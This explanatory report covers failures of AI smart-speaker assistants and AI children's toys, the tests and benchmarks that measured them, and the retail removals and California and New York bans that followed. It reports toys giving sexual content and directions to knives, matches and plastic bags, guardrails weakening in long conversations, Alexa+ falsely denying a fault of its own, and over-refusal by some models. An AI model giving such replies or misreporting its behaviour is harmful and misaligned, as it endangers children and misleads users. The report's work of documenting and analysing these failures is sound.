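The safeguard blocked the camera but let through the sentences that introduced it. A filter that checked only those sentences would probably have passed them too, since an adult choosing a dress for a party might welcome the same offer. The software needed to account for the listener being a child, and in this case it had a child profile with that information.

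Amazon changed the feature so that when a child profile is active, Alexa says that Show and Tell is unavailable. Hosterman objected that a device should not say such things to a child with or without a profile. She has a point, because the change does not protect a child who talks to a speaker in adult mode. The feature may also become more common, since in October 2026 Amazon began selling an Echo Studio speaker with a camera that can recognise objects people hold up.

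This was a single report, but screenshots supported it and Amazon confirmed that the feature had malfunctioned. It is the only clear case of an inappropriate reply among the two assistants' main failures.

### False answers and invented visitors

False answers are more common in the reports. One Alexa+ user on Reddit reported asking for the local post office and getting the address of a law firm in another town. According to Trock, the user could repeat the error. When the same user asked Alexa+ to turn on a light, it said it could not find any of the ten smart plugs in the house.

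Google's fixes confirm that Gemini made several false statements. In May 2026 Google made Gemini less likely to say wrongly that it couldn't do something, such as play music. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in November Google fixed a fault that made Gemini insist nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music. These errors are annoying, but the person in the room can hear that they are wrong.

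A false report from a camera is harder to check, because people mostly read it when they are away from home. Gemini can describe what a Google camera has recorded and summarise the day's events. Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025) collected several complaints from that October:

- One user learned that "Michael" had taken out the trash. Nobody of that name lived there, and the user had done it himself.
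- A man who lived alone read that "Sarah" had taken out the bins and walked her dogs. He had one dog.
- A third user's system reported that his friend David had visited and vacuumed the living room, but David had not been there and nobody had vacuumed.

Nobody has verified these reports, and Android Authority found no widespread pattern. Google replied that the features were in early access and that it was investing heavily in identifying people correctly. It did not explain where the names had come from. The model writing the description may have added a name because sentences about people at home often contain one.

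Ars Technica's *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* provides better evidence because its reviewer compared the alerts with the video. Gemini mistook a dog or an empty room for a person several times. After a few such alerts, the reviewer expected to ignore even a correct one about a stranger in the house. So a mistake that looks harmless can make a security camera less safe. A Google spokesperson said that owners could not turn off the AI description and still keep the basic notification.

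A filter for offensive language can't help here, because a report that Michael took out the trash isn't offensive. A simple rule might work better for invented names. The software could use only names the owner has entered and write "a person" for everybody else. This rule would not have stopped the report about the deer, or the one about David if his name was already in the system.

### Growling and "la"

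In June 2026, a family asked Alexa+ to count to 40 in Spanish, and it made breathing and guttural noises while two five-year-olds were listening, according to TechRadar. On July 2, Amazon said that it had fixed the fault and that the model that turns text into speech had caused it, according to PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát*. A filter that checks the text of a reply would probably not have caught the fault, because the text may well have been an ordinary list of numbers.

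In September and early October, several users reported that Alexa+ had got stuck repeating the syllable "la" for minutes at a time. McNeal (2026), in *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out*, found reports on Reddit and published a video of one example. One user said it had gone on for ten minutes. Amazon confirmed the fault, said it affected a small number of Alexa+ users, and began to release a fix. It did not say exactly how many users were affected or what caused the fault.

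A user who had been talking to Alexa+ about a virtual world said that the repetition also appeared in the written transcript, which suggests that this fault had a different origin from the growling. If the transcript came from the model's text output, the model was producing the syllable. After 50 repetitions of "la", the most likely next syllable is another "la", and each repetition strengthens the pattern.

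The same user asked Alexa+ about it afterwards, and it suggested that the sound had come from somewhere else or that the user had misheard. This reply was false, which is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's account of its own behaviour as evidence, whether it denies a fault or, as in Texas, apologises for one.

Amazon could probably prevent long repetitions without understanding their cause, by having a program stop the speaker when it has said the same syllable 20 times in a row. This would rarely interrupt anything useful, except a few songs.

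### What the restrictions prevent

Early access limits how many people encounter a new fault before the company can fix it, but it did this much less once most owners in 19 countries could join. The person who signed up has agreed to try unfinished software, but the rest of the family and their visitors have not. Google's earlier test of LaMDA on phones avoided this problem because each user had their own app.

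Subscriptions affect safety as well as revenue. Gemini Live, Google's free-flowing conversation mode, requires a plan that started at $10 a month. The same requirement applied when it reached first-generation speakers in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google is expanding Gemini Live to first-gen smart speakers and displays*. This keeps some households out of long conversations, in which guardrails are most likely to weaken. But since April, all early access users have had the option to ask follow-up questions without the wake word. Amazon's price is an even weaker barrier because Alexa+, which cost $19.99 a month at launch, came free with a Prime membership, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon's Alexa gets a brain transplant, showcases Amazon Bedrock, Nova*.

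Child profiles and voice recognition let the same speaker give a child and an adult different answers, which neither FoloToy's bear nor Grok's voice menu did reliably. These features work only if a parent sets them up and the software applies them to the right person. A dedicated children's speaker is simpler because its child settings are on by default, though ConnectSafely notes that someone can switch them off on the Echo Dot Kids.

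Approved news sources make it less likely that a speaker will repeat a conspiracy theory from an obscure website, as Google Home did in 2017. Alexa+ draws on the Associated Press, Reuters, Politico and the *Washington Post*, according to Fortune (2025). Gemini for Home users can choose which broadcasters to hear in a news brief, or ask for the latest news and get an interactive summary. A summary can distort a reliable article, much as the older Alexa did when it read out one sentence of a warning. In November 2026 Google added a button that shows which websites Gemini used for an answer, but only on devices with a screen.

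A household can switch back from a bad assistant if the old one is still available. Trock reported that some Alexa+ users went back to the original Alexa because they found it more responsive. Google's users will lose this option on August 2, 2027, when the company retires Google Assistant on home devices (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*). After that, a family that doesn't trust Gemini can use stricter filters or stop talking to the speaker. Google will also no longer be able to spot a bad update by a rise in the number of people switching back.

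### Why outsiders cannot compare the two

Neither company has published how often its assistant gives a false, offensive or dangerous reply, how many bad replies its filters miss, how many harmless ones they block, or how often a smart speaker misidentifies a child as an adult. Amazon's researchers reported such figures for the Alexa Prize filter in 2018, so a company can measure at least some of them.

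The number of news stories is a poor measure of how often each assistant fails. Alexa+ has had more embarrassing headlines about strange noises, but it also has hundreds of millions of users, and Google has not said how many homes use Gemini. Ten complaints among a million homes would be a worse record than 100 among 100 million. The two assistants also do different things. Gemini invented visitors in its camera summaries, a feature many speaker owners never use.

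Independent testing would be slow. If an assistant gives one bad reply in a million, a tester needs about three million replies to have a 95 percent chance of hearing one. Asking a single speaker one question every 30 seconds, day and night, would take nearly three years. Amazon and Google could test much faster because they can send millions of questions straight to their servers. They could then publish the results with the questions, filter settings and rules for judging answers, since readers could not compare the two assistants from percentages alone.

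## Tests of children's toys and models in 2026

Parents have to rely mostly on outside tests to learn how often an AI toy gives a bad reply. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared in January, and the BBC, NBC News and PIRG published tests in November. All four found replies that few parents would want a child to hear. Their results are hard to combine because the testers asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

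### How the tests differed

Common Sense Media tested Bondu, Curio's plush alien Grem, and Miko 3, the small robot that PIRG had tested in 2025. The researchers used accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They asked prepared questions, played freely with the toys, and rated the replies for suitability.

The BBC tried Grem and a plush rabbit called Doubao, sold online in Britain as My Baby Bunny for £75. Stan writes that a reporter asked the rabbit several questions about how babies are made. Ancsy (2026) reports in *„Nem tudok segíteni a megölésedben”* that the BBC also had families use both toys at home.

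*AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises play sessions that NBC News held with several toys. PIRG tested seven toys on much the same subjects as the year before.

| Test | Toys | Who talked to them | What the testers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, January | 3 | Researchers with child accounts | Share of replies unsuitable for children |
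| BBC, November | 2 | A reporter, and families at home | Individual replies |
| NBC News, November | Several | Testers in play sessions | Individual replies |
| PIRG, November | 7 | Researchers, in conversations of varying length | Which toys gave sexual answers or help with dangerous objects |

Counting the toys that gave bad replies does not distinguish a toy that gave one in an hour from a toy that gave fifty. The percentage of replies that are bad does, but it depends heavily on the questions. A tester who asks mostly about drugs will get a higher percentage than one who asks mostly about dinosaurs.

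### What the toys said

Common Sense Media rated 27 percent of the replies unsuitable for children, including replies about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role-play. Many replies were also too complicated for a young child to understand. All three toys had guardrails that worked on some subjects. For example, when a tester put an obvious stereotype to the toys, the toys often began by saying it wasn't true.

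The most disturbing replies in the NBC News test came from a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, whose maker advertised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three. The cat described in graphic detail the mass killing of the Rohingya in Myanmar and the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners in the Second World War. It also defined a violent sexual crime. Three large retailers agreed to stop selling it.

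The cat's answer about Myanmar was broadly accurate, and a teacher could use much of it with 16-year-olds, but it was unsuitable for a listener who might be three. Very few three-year-olds will ask about the Rohingya, though a six-year-old could repeat a word from the news. A reply that soldiers had hurt many people and forced others to leave their homes would be true and much easier for a child to hear.

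A $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo did worst in PIRG's test. Both gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous things, and both became less safe as the conversation went on, Daily Voice reports. The panda gave a ten-point list of places in a house where a researcher might find knives, and explained how to light a match. A yeti from Ebloma directed young children to batteries and plastic bags, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026).

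Campaigners in Britain found similar problems in another plush bunny, from the brand Luocute. Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that the toy gave sexual replies when an adult from the group Alliance 4 Children spoke to it as a young child would. The group wants such toys off the market, so it had a motive to find a bad reply, but it recorded a video.

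The seller also advertises that the Luocute bunny can imitate a parent's voice, which could make any bad reply more dangerous because a small child has learned to obey that voice. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that later in November, a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. Twitter users had made Tay repeat hateful messages in the same way. An older brother could do this to a toy without any technical skill.

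### The Alilo bunny

Alilo markets its plastic bunny for children aged three and up and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot. PIRG tested the bunny by the end of 2025 and got sexually explicit answers, though the bunny was not one of the four toys in PIRG's November 2025 report. In December 2025 Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review and verification process".

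A year later, the bunny again gave PIRG explicit answers. It also told researchers where to look for bleach, knives, batteries and plastic bags. PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient".

Alilo has not explained what it changed, so the reason for the failure is uncertain. The company may have done very little, or it may have blocked the particular words in PIRG's first transcripts, which would not stop the same conversation in other words. The fix may also have worked only in short conversations. PIRG said that the guardrails broke down and that the bunny "eventually" gave explicit information, which supports this last explanation. If Alilo's staff had tested the fix with single questions, they could easily have believed that it worked.

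FoloToy's bear Kumma did pass PIRG's later test. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy and the halt in sales probably gave the company a stronger incentive than bad publicity alone, but two companies are too few to show that this is why Kumma passed.

The bunny's answer about plastic bags shows how hard such replies are to filter. The toy listed the kitchen, a drawer, the pantry and a closet, then suggested checking those places together. That would help an adult packing lunches, but a plastic bag can suffocate a three-year-old. As with Alexa's penny challenge, the wording is not offensive, so a filter has to account for both the object's dangers and the listener's age.

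### What the better toys do differently

Miko told Newsweek that PIRG's 2026 report had named its robot as the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. This is the company's own description, but *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that PIRG's researchers did note improvements in the Miko 3. The robot protested less often than in earlier tests when the researchers ended a conversation, and parents could switch its chatbot off completely.

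Miko also said that its robot did better than leading general-purpose models on the company's internal child-safety tests, but it gave Newsweek no figures. It mentioned a certificate under COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy, but a privacy certificate is not good evidence about what the robot says.

Grem did well in the BBC's test. When the reporter asked about sensitive matters, such as how to run away from home, it directed her to an adult. Curio told the BBC that child safety guides its product development.

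The better toys have several features in common with each other, or had them in earlier tests:

- They send the child to an adult. The Miko 3 usually did this in 2025, as Grem did in 2026.
- They have an age setting, which Kumma lacked in 2025.
- They prevent long conversations about a bad subject. Kumma now ends them, and the Miko 3's short memory had a similar effect in 2025.

Price is a poor guide. The panda cost more than Grem or Kumma, which both sell for $99.

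These are plausible reasons for the better results, but the toys also differ in their models and filters, so comparing finished toys can't separate the causes. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, PIRG said in December 2025 that toymakers were obviously adding guardrails that made their products more suitable for children than ordinary ChatGPT, but that the guardrails varied in effectiveness.

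Common Sense Media also tested Grem and the Miko 3, along with Bondu, and found 27 percent of the replies unsuitable. That figure covers all three toys, so Bondu may account for more than its share. Curio and Miko also had ten months to improve their software before November. But some of the contrast probably comes from the tests' different standards. A reply that encourages a child to treat the toy as a best friend could fail a test of healthy boundaries without containing anything about sex or knives. The Miko 3 may therefore be acceptable to a parent who worries mainly about explicit content but not to one who worries about emotional attachment.

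A child setting does not guarantee protection. PIRG's researchers found that a robotic pet from Ropet photographed one of them while its Minor Mode was on, although Ropet says this mode prevents new photos.

### Toys that repeat Chinese government positions

A political answer can embarrass a toy's seller even if the toy handles every question about sex and knives safely. The clearest example is the plush toy that told NBC News testers that Taiwan is part of China. In the 2026 test, some toys had trouble spelling "apple", and some switched from English to Mandarin without warning. The switching suggests that companies had adapted these toys from products for Chinese speakers and had not tested them enough in English.

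The answer about Taiwan may be the result of safety training that worked as intended. China's standard counts harm to the national image as a safety risk, and parents in China would probably complain about the opposite answer. If a toymaker uses a model trained for that standard in an exported toy, it exports the political training too.

Ordinary child-safety measures don't prevent this answer about Taiwan, because it is calm and contains nothing dangerous. Telling the model that the listener is five wouldn't change what it says about Taiwan either. If someone thought to test the toy with questions about Taiwan, the importer could ask for a different model or add an instruction to leave disputed borders to parents and teachers.

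### How often children hear such replies

Common Sense Media also surveyed parents. Of those whose children used AI toys, 4 percent said that the toy had said something inappropriate, and 33 percent were unsure. Because its own figure was 27 percent, the organisation concludes that the real rate is much higher than parents report.

One of the two figures is a share of families and the other is a share of replies. If 27 percent of replies in ordinary play were unsuitable, a child who heard ten replies would have a 96 percent chance of hearing at least one unsuitable one, and nearly every family with such a toy would have had one on the first afternoon. Parents miss a lot, especially when the child plays alone, and they may not object to everything a professional reviewer would, but they seem unlikely to miss that much. It is more likely that the testers raised difficult subjects far more often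 than children do. The true rate in ordinary play is probably well below 27 percent, although nobody has measured it.

The BBC's home trial comes closest to ordinary play. The parents were disappointed that Grem talked too much and the rabbit was slow to respond, but their children heard no dangerous replies. That is mildly reassuring, though a trial with a few families can't rule out rare failures. Even if the children had heard 300 replies, all of them fine, the rate of bad ones could still be as high as 1 percent.

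Adults asked most of the questions in the other tests, and some of the questions were leading. Repeatedly bringing up sex for half an hour is a legitimate way for a researcher to find faults, but it can't show how often a child would encounter them. The BBC reporter's questions about babies were more realistic, because young children do ask them.

The samples of toys are also small. PIRG found serious problems in two of the seven toys it tested, while campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone. PIRG did not choose the seven at random, but even if it had, the share of AI toys on the market with such problems could be anywhere from about 4 to 71 percent.

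Each result also applies only to the time of the test, since the Miko 3 and Kumma both behaved differently in 2026 than in 2025. None of the four tests counted children who had been hurt. A toy that tells children where to find matches creates a risk, but it is unknown how many children then go and get them.

### Laboratory tests of the models

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions without buying a toy, and they can change one thing at a time. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, therefore give better evidence than tests of toys do about what makes a model safer for children.

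*MinorBench* (2025) compared the same six models under several system prompts. With no instructions about child safety, most of the models refused fewer than 10 percent of the questions that they shouldn't answer for a child. Explicit instructions greatly raised the refusal rate for nearly all of them, but at least one model still refused no more than 30 percent. Models designed to reason at length before answering were less consistent than the others.

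The improvement also varied by subject. Some combinations of model and instructions refused every sexual question, but results on physical danger remained inconsistent, and no instructions produced reliably safe answers about self-harm or profanity. Without instructions, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, refused only 2 percent of the questions about danger. This may help explain why the toys said where to find knives and matches. Providers train their models to be careful about sex with all users, but a model can reasonably tell an adult where people keep matches.

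Jiao and Afroogh (2025), in *Safe-Child-LLM*, tested eight models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with 200 hostile prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. They graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 5, which separates clumsy refusals from good ones, and found what they call critical safety deficiencies. But they took the prompts from collections that researchers use to attack models, and a seven-year-old is more likely to ask a plain question than to attempt a jailbreak.

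*LLM Safety for Children* (2025) examined whole conversations with six models. Meta's Llama models did best, but 29.6 percent of their conversations contained at least one harmful reply. GPT-4o, the largest model in the study, did worst. It was also Kumma's default model when PIRG first tested the bear.

The 29.6 percent figure describes a much lower rate of failure than Common Sense Media's 27 percent, because it counts conversations with at least one harmful reply rather than individual replies. If each conversation had ten replies, about 3.4 percent of replies would have to be harmful to produce that figure.

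Most of the models in these three studies are now old, and current ones would very likely do better. The figures are still relevant to toys, because a toymaker can keep using an old, cheap model for years and the buyer can't tell.

A more recent benchmark, KIDBench, tests how much a model gains from knowing that it is talking to a child. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote realistic questions for ages 7 to 11 in ten categories, and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 5 using criteria from developmental psychology. They put the questions to each model in three ways:

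1. with no sign that a child was asking
2. with hints that the speaker was a child
3. with an instruction that gave the child's age.

Hints that the user was a child improved the scores by 8.6 to 46.8 percent, and stating the child's age improved them by a further 9.9 to 30.4 percent. At the low end of both ranges, a model that scored 3.0 without either would score about 3.3 with hints and 3.6 with the age stated.

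A toymaker can therefore get a real improvement from one sentence in the system prompt. It is also better placed to write that sentence than a smart speaker maker, because it knows roughly who will use the product.

The sentence isn't enough by itself. In simulated conversations, answer quality fell by as much as 0.96 points, more than the model in this example gained from the hints and the age combined. This is further evidence of conversational drift, from a setting where the researchers could repeat the same kind of conversation with different models.

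Arif and colleagues also found that safety varied across languages and countries. The Luocute bunny's seller advertises 66 languages, so a British test in English gives little assurance to a London family that speaks Bengali or Polish to the toy.

The team built two models, one that rates replies for child safety and one that writes replies. The first could serve as a filter in a toy and would suit that job better than a general classifier for offensive language. But neither *Safe-Child-LLM* nor KIDBench covers children under seven, while companies sell these toy bunnies and cats for three-year-olds. A model that handles a nine-year-old's question about drugs well may still give a three-year-old an answer that is far too long.

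### Needless refusals and false alarms

A benchmark that contains only questions a model should refuse can't show whether the model is too cautious, which is why China's standard has a second refusal test. In *LLM Safety for Children*, the Llama models had the fewest harmful conversations but also a high refusal rate, so they may have achieved some of that safety by refusing harmless questions. A quality scale such as KIDBench's can also detect excessive caution if the grader marks down unhelpful answers.

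My Baby Bunny gave the BBC reporter a good answer about how babies are made. It said that a sperm and an egg meet, which is accurate and not explicit, whereas an overcautious toy might have refused to answer.

It gave its crisis message after apparently mishearing her question about the word "sexual". It replied, "I can't help with killing you", and advised her to move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. When she said she hadn't mentioned self-harm, it apologised.

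The reporter had only been asking about babies, so a model that used the whole conversation, as the robot in the Swedish preschool test did, might have treated the transcript as unreliable. The rabbit's software either did not use the context or followed a rule to treat any possible mention of suicide as an emergency.

Such a rule makes sense because missing a real cry for help is much worse than frightening somebody by mistake. But real cries for help are rare in a toddler's conversation, so most alarms will be false. Suppose children say a million things to a toy and ten of them are about self-harm. If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly reacts to one in 10,000 of the other remarks, it will give about 100 false alarms, and about 11 of every 12 crisis messages will be responses to remarks that had nothing to do with self-harm.

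A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more children in danger. Changing the message is a better solution. A three-year-old may find it harder than most adults to laugh off a mistaken warning about killing. Children of five and under engage in magical thinking, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), so they may believe that the rabbit is alive and knows something they don't. The toy could instead say that it might have misheard, ask the child to repeat what they said, and suggest telling a grown-up if anything hurts or feels scary. That reply would suit all twelve children. If the second answer still suggested danger, the toy could tell the child to fetch an adult at once, and the company could alert the parent.

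Paul Clarke, who founded the British toymaker Play Tech AI, told the BBC that the rabbit's reply did not surprise him and that people in the business were "crying out for the industry to be regulated".

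## Age rules, retailers' checks and sales bans

California's governor signed a four-year ban on AI toys in September 2026, and New York's governor signed a five-year ban in November. Amazon removed most AI toys from its store in early December. Model providers have had age rules for longer, but these have not kept their models out of toys for small children.

### Model providers' age rules

OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13, but companies can still build toys for younger children on its models, partly because the toymaker holds the account and the child never signs up. *SB 867* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's toy ban, notes that three of the four toys in PIRG's 2025 test relied on some version of ChatGPT. In it, legislative staff questioned how toymakers could appropriately market such toys for three-year-olds.

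Google's terms ban the use of its models in products for minors. xAI's and OpenAI's terms are less strict, because they set age limits for users but don't ban products for minors. But of the providers that PIRG's staff signed up with, only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors.

Classifiers like OpenAI's can detect sexual conversations, but they would be a poor way to enforce a rule like Google's, because a toy bear's conversations about dinosaurs contain nothing to flag.

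A seller's claim to use a particular model may also be false. FoloToy advertised GPT-5.1 for its bear while OpenAI said that FoloToy's access was still revoked. A provider could investigate such a case cheaply by buying the toy, saying a very unusual sentence to it and searching its own records for that sentence. A match would identify the account, even if the toymaker had opened it under another name. If there was no match, the advertising was probably wrong, or the toy was reaching the model through another company's service.

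Mattel, the maker of Barbie, announced in June 2025 that it would work with OpenAI. AllMind AI, an automated news service, reported later that year that the first products were for families and older users. Mattel was not among the brands that campaigners listed when Amazon removed AI toys in December 2026. A product for adults would avoid both OpenAI's age limit and the new state bans, but one for 14-year-olds would be illegal in California if it counted as a companion toy.

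### How Amazon came to remove AI toys

For its 2026 test, PIRG bought six of the seven toys on Amazon, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). The three toys that NBC News tested were among Amazon's top-ranking AI toys. Amazon first removed a toy bunny that PIRG had tested, then other toys that had tested badly, according to Constantin's *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (2026).

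On November 23, the campaign groups Fairplay, Alliance 4 Children and Set@16, along with more than 150 other organisations and experts, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026) reported that the groups and experts came from six continents. By December 2, Amazon had confirmed that it was removing unapproved brands' AI toys and that brands now needed its approval to sell them.

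According to Fairplay, the products Amazon removed included toys from Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. Miko's robot and Curio's plush alien had done comparatively well in the November tests, while Alilo's bunny and Contixo's cat had done very badly, so Amazon did not simply follow the test results. A brand with a good toy can presumably return once Amazon approves the toy.

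Some AI toys stayed on sale. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks". On December 3, Hale (2026) also reported finding toys labelled for children in a search of Amazon's US store (*Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys, but Kid-Labeled Ones Still Showed Up*). Fairplay said AI companions marketed to adults also remained available.

### What Amazon's approval covers

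Amazon says approved brands must offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws and get parents' consent where the law requires it. TechSpot reports that their toys must also have content filtering and parental controls, and let parents review and delete their child's data.

The privacy rules are fairly specific, but "content filtering" could mean anything from a list of 50 swear words to a classifier that reads the whole conversation. The criteria Amazon has described don't include a maximum rate of bad replies or a minimum length for test conversations. They also don't cover whether a brand needs new approval when it changes its model.

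Amazon now gives AI toys the same extra screening as life jackets, car tyres and fire extinguishers. It may ask sellers of these products for additional liability insurance, tests by an outside laboratory or repeated testing. Repeated testing would be much more useful than a single certificate, because a toymaker can replace a toy's language model overnight. Insurance pays after somebody gets hurt, but an insurer might require good tests before selling a policy.

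Franz wants Amazon to make the process transparent and to involve experts on child development. Another reason for transparency is that Amazon sells a children's speaker with its own AI assistant, so it now decides which of its competitors may sell in its store. There is no evidence that this influenced the removals, but published criteria would let a rejected toymaker check whether it had been treated fairly.

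Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements, and that it may suspend sellers who break its rules. However, TechSpot reports that Walmart, Amazon, Macy's and Target pulled Contixo's cat from their online stores after the NBC News test. Either Walmart's checks had missed the cat or its requirements at the time did not cover what the cat said.

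eBay had not taken similar action by December 3, according to Franz. Its position matters because a seller who loses access to Amazon can list the same toy there within minutes.

### California's ban

GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the text of the California law, which the governor approved on September 10. From January 1, 2027, nobody may make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, keep one to sell, or offer one to a retailer. The ban ends on January 1, 2031, unless the legislature extends it.

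A product has to meet two definitions before the ban applies:

- A **toy** is a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16".
- A **companion chatbot** is an AI system that adapts its human-like replies to the user and can meet social needs, for example by seeming like a person and keeping up a relationship from one conversation to the next.

The second definition comes from an earlier Californian law on companion chatbots. It excludes customer-service bots and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. It also excludes stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship across several interactions nor produce replies likely to cause an emotional response.

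The draft that the committee analysed in June set the age at under 18 and covered products that the manufacturer "designed or intended" for play. The final wording also covers products marketed for play, which makes it harder for a company that advertises a toy to children to claim that it never intended them to use it.

Enforcement depends on private lawsuits. Anyone injured by a violation can ask a court to stop it and can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A family whose child was burned following a toy's advice would have an obvious injury. It is less clear whether a family could sue merely for having paid for a toy that the shop should not have sold.

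Parents may keep the toys they already own. But the ban applies to any "person", so a Californian who sells a used AI bear online in 2028 would technically break the law.

### New York's ban

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) forbids anyone to make, exchange, distribute or sell a "chatbot toy", meaning a children's toy that contains an "AI companion", in the state, or to hold one for sale. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the ban on November 24, 2026. It takes effect on February 22, 2027, and expires five years later.

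The ban takes its definition of an AI companion from an earlier New York law, which broadly describes a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship. Its definition of a children's toy comes from federal law and covers products for children aged 12 or under. Hughes (2026) reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that the ban applies to both online and physical shops.

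The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost a company up to $450,000.

The sales ban covers every seller, but the enforcement section mentions only an "operator", meaning someone who "operates or provides" an AI companion in a toy. A toymaker that runs the chatbot is clearly an operator. A shop that sells the toy may or may not "provide" the companion, and a court might have to decide.

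### An invented fox and a smart speaker

Suppose a company makes a plush fox for children aged four to eight. The fox runs on a language model, remembers what a child told it yesterday and calls itself the child's friend. Both bans clearly apply. The table shows what would probably happen if the company changed one feature at a time, and includes an ordinary smart speaker for comparison.

| Product | California | New York |
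|---|---|---|
| The fox as described | Banned | Banned |
| The same fox, made and marketed for ages 13 to 15 | Banned | Probably legal |
| The same fox, labelled "18+" but advertised with pictures of small children | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| A fox that forgets each conversation | Unclear | Unclear |
| A fox that plays only recorded lines | Legal | Legal |
| A general smart speaker | Probably legal | Probably legal |

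A toy fox that doesn't remember past conversations is a hard case because both laws concern continuing relationships. A toymaker might remove the fox's memory and argue that it was no longer a companion. This would probably make the fox safer, since frequently clearing a conversation limits how far its replies drift, but the fox could still give a four-year-old dangerous advice in its first reply.

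The smart speaker avoids these restrictions mainly because it is not a toy. California's exception for speakers seems to suit older models that set timers and played music. An assistant that remembers a family and tells a child bedtime stories may well sustain a relationship and cause emotional responses, so its maker could not safely rely on the exception. If the maker shaped the speaker like an animal and sold it as a playmate, it would have a serious legal problem.

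Both bans therefore depend on how a company presents a device as well as what the device can do. They cover the fox but not a kitchen speaker, even though a four-year-old can hear the same bad answer from either.

### Rules about what a device says

Neither ban sets a standard for a toy's replies, so both would apply to a toy that had never given a bad answer as well as to Alilo's bunny.

California's earlier law does regulate conversations and, among other things, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

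These rules suit teenagers using phones better than small children using talking toys. A three-year-old will rarely talk to a toy for three hours, and most toy bears can't show pictures. Kumma's descriptions of sexual practices in 2025 might not have broken the sexual-content rule, as long as the bear didn't tell the user to try them. This law will still apply after the toy ban expires, but it would need changes to protect small children properly.

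In October 2026, New York separately barred companies from offering minors chatbot features that encourage self-harm, foster emotional dependency or engage them in sexually explicit conversations. The law addresses the content directly, but a company can reliably comply only if it knows the listener is a minor.

The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for dangerous products. Its acting chairman, Peter A Feldman, said in a speech at the Toy Fair trade show that the CPSC "is not a content regulator" (*Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He said that it could not evaluate psychological harm, or physical harm not directly caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation.

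That probably leaves out most bad replies. The agency could act if a toy bear's battery burned a child. If a child got burned after the bear explained how to light a match, a lawyer could argue that talking is part of the bear's "operation", but Feldman's speech suggests the agency would be reluctant to accept this.

Congress has not set national rules for AI toys. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* (2026) mentions a federal bill on AI toys and a Maryland bill that died. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to strengthen protections for minors who use AI, but also to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the Canadian Toy Association's *AI in Toys State and Federal Updates*.

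New European Union toy safety rules require makers of connected toys to assess risks to children's mental health, Constantin reports. J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children told Giella that the British government has the power to act against AI toys but has not used it.

### Why supporters want a pause

State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the Californian law, argues that parents already rely on safety laws for toys and that the same standards should apply to the technology inside them. His office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* describes the ban as a way to give lawmakers time to modernise those standards. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1.

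Kumma and the Alilo bunny failed in long conversations, which parents can't easily test, and a company can change a toy after selling it. These are good reasons to act before the technology is perfect. Hochul said that parents should not have to worry about "dangerous chatbots disguised as toys" (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*).

Many of the bill's supporters also worry that children will become attached to chatbots, which a filter can't prevent. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California told the Assembly committee that children develop through imaginative play and through relationships with trusted adults and other children. It warned that companion chatbots are meant to simulate such relationships. The advocacy group Children Now, which sponsored the bill, said that young children often believe conversational AI has human-like intentions and authority.

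The strongest reason for a ban that lasts years rather than months is that it takes years to find out how a three-year-old changes after two years with a chatbot as a best friend. A toymaker can measure how often a toy bear talks about knives much sooner. A bear that never says anything wrong might even be worse for the child's development, because the child would have less reason to stop talking to it.

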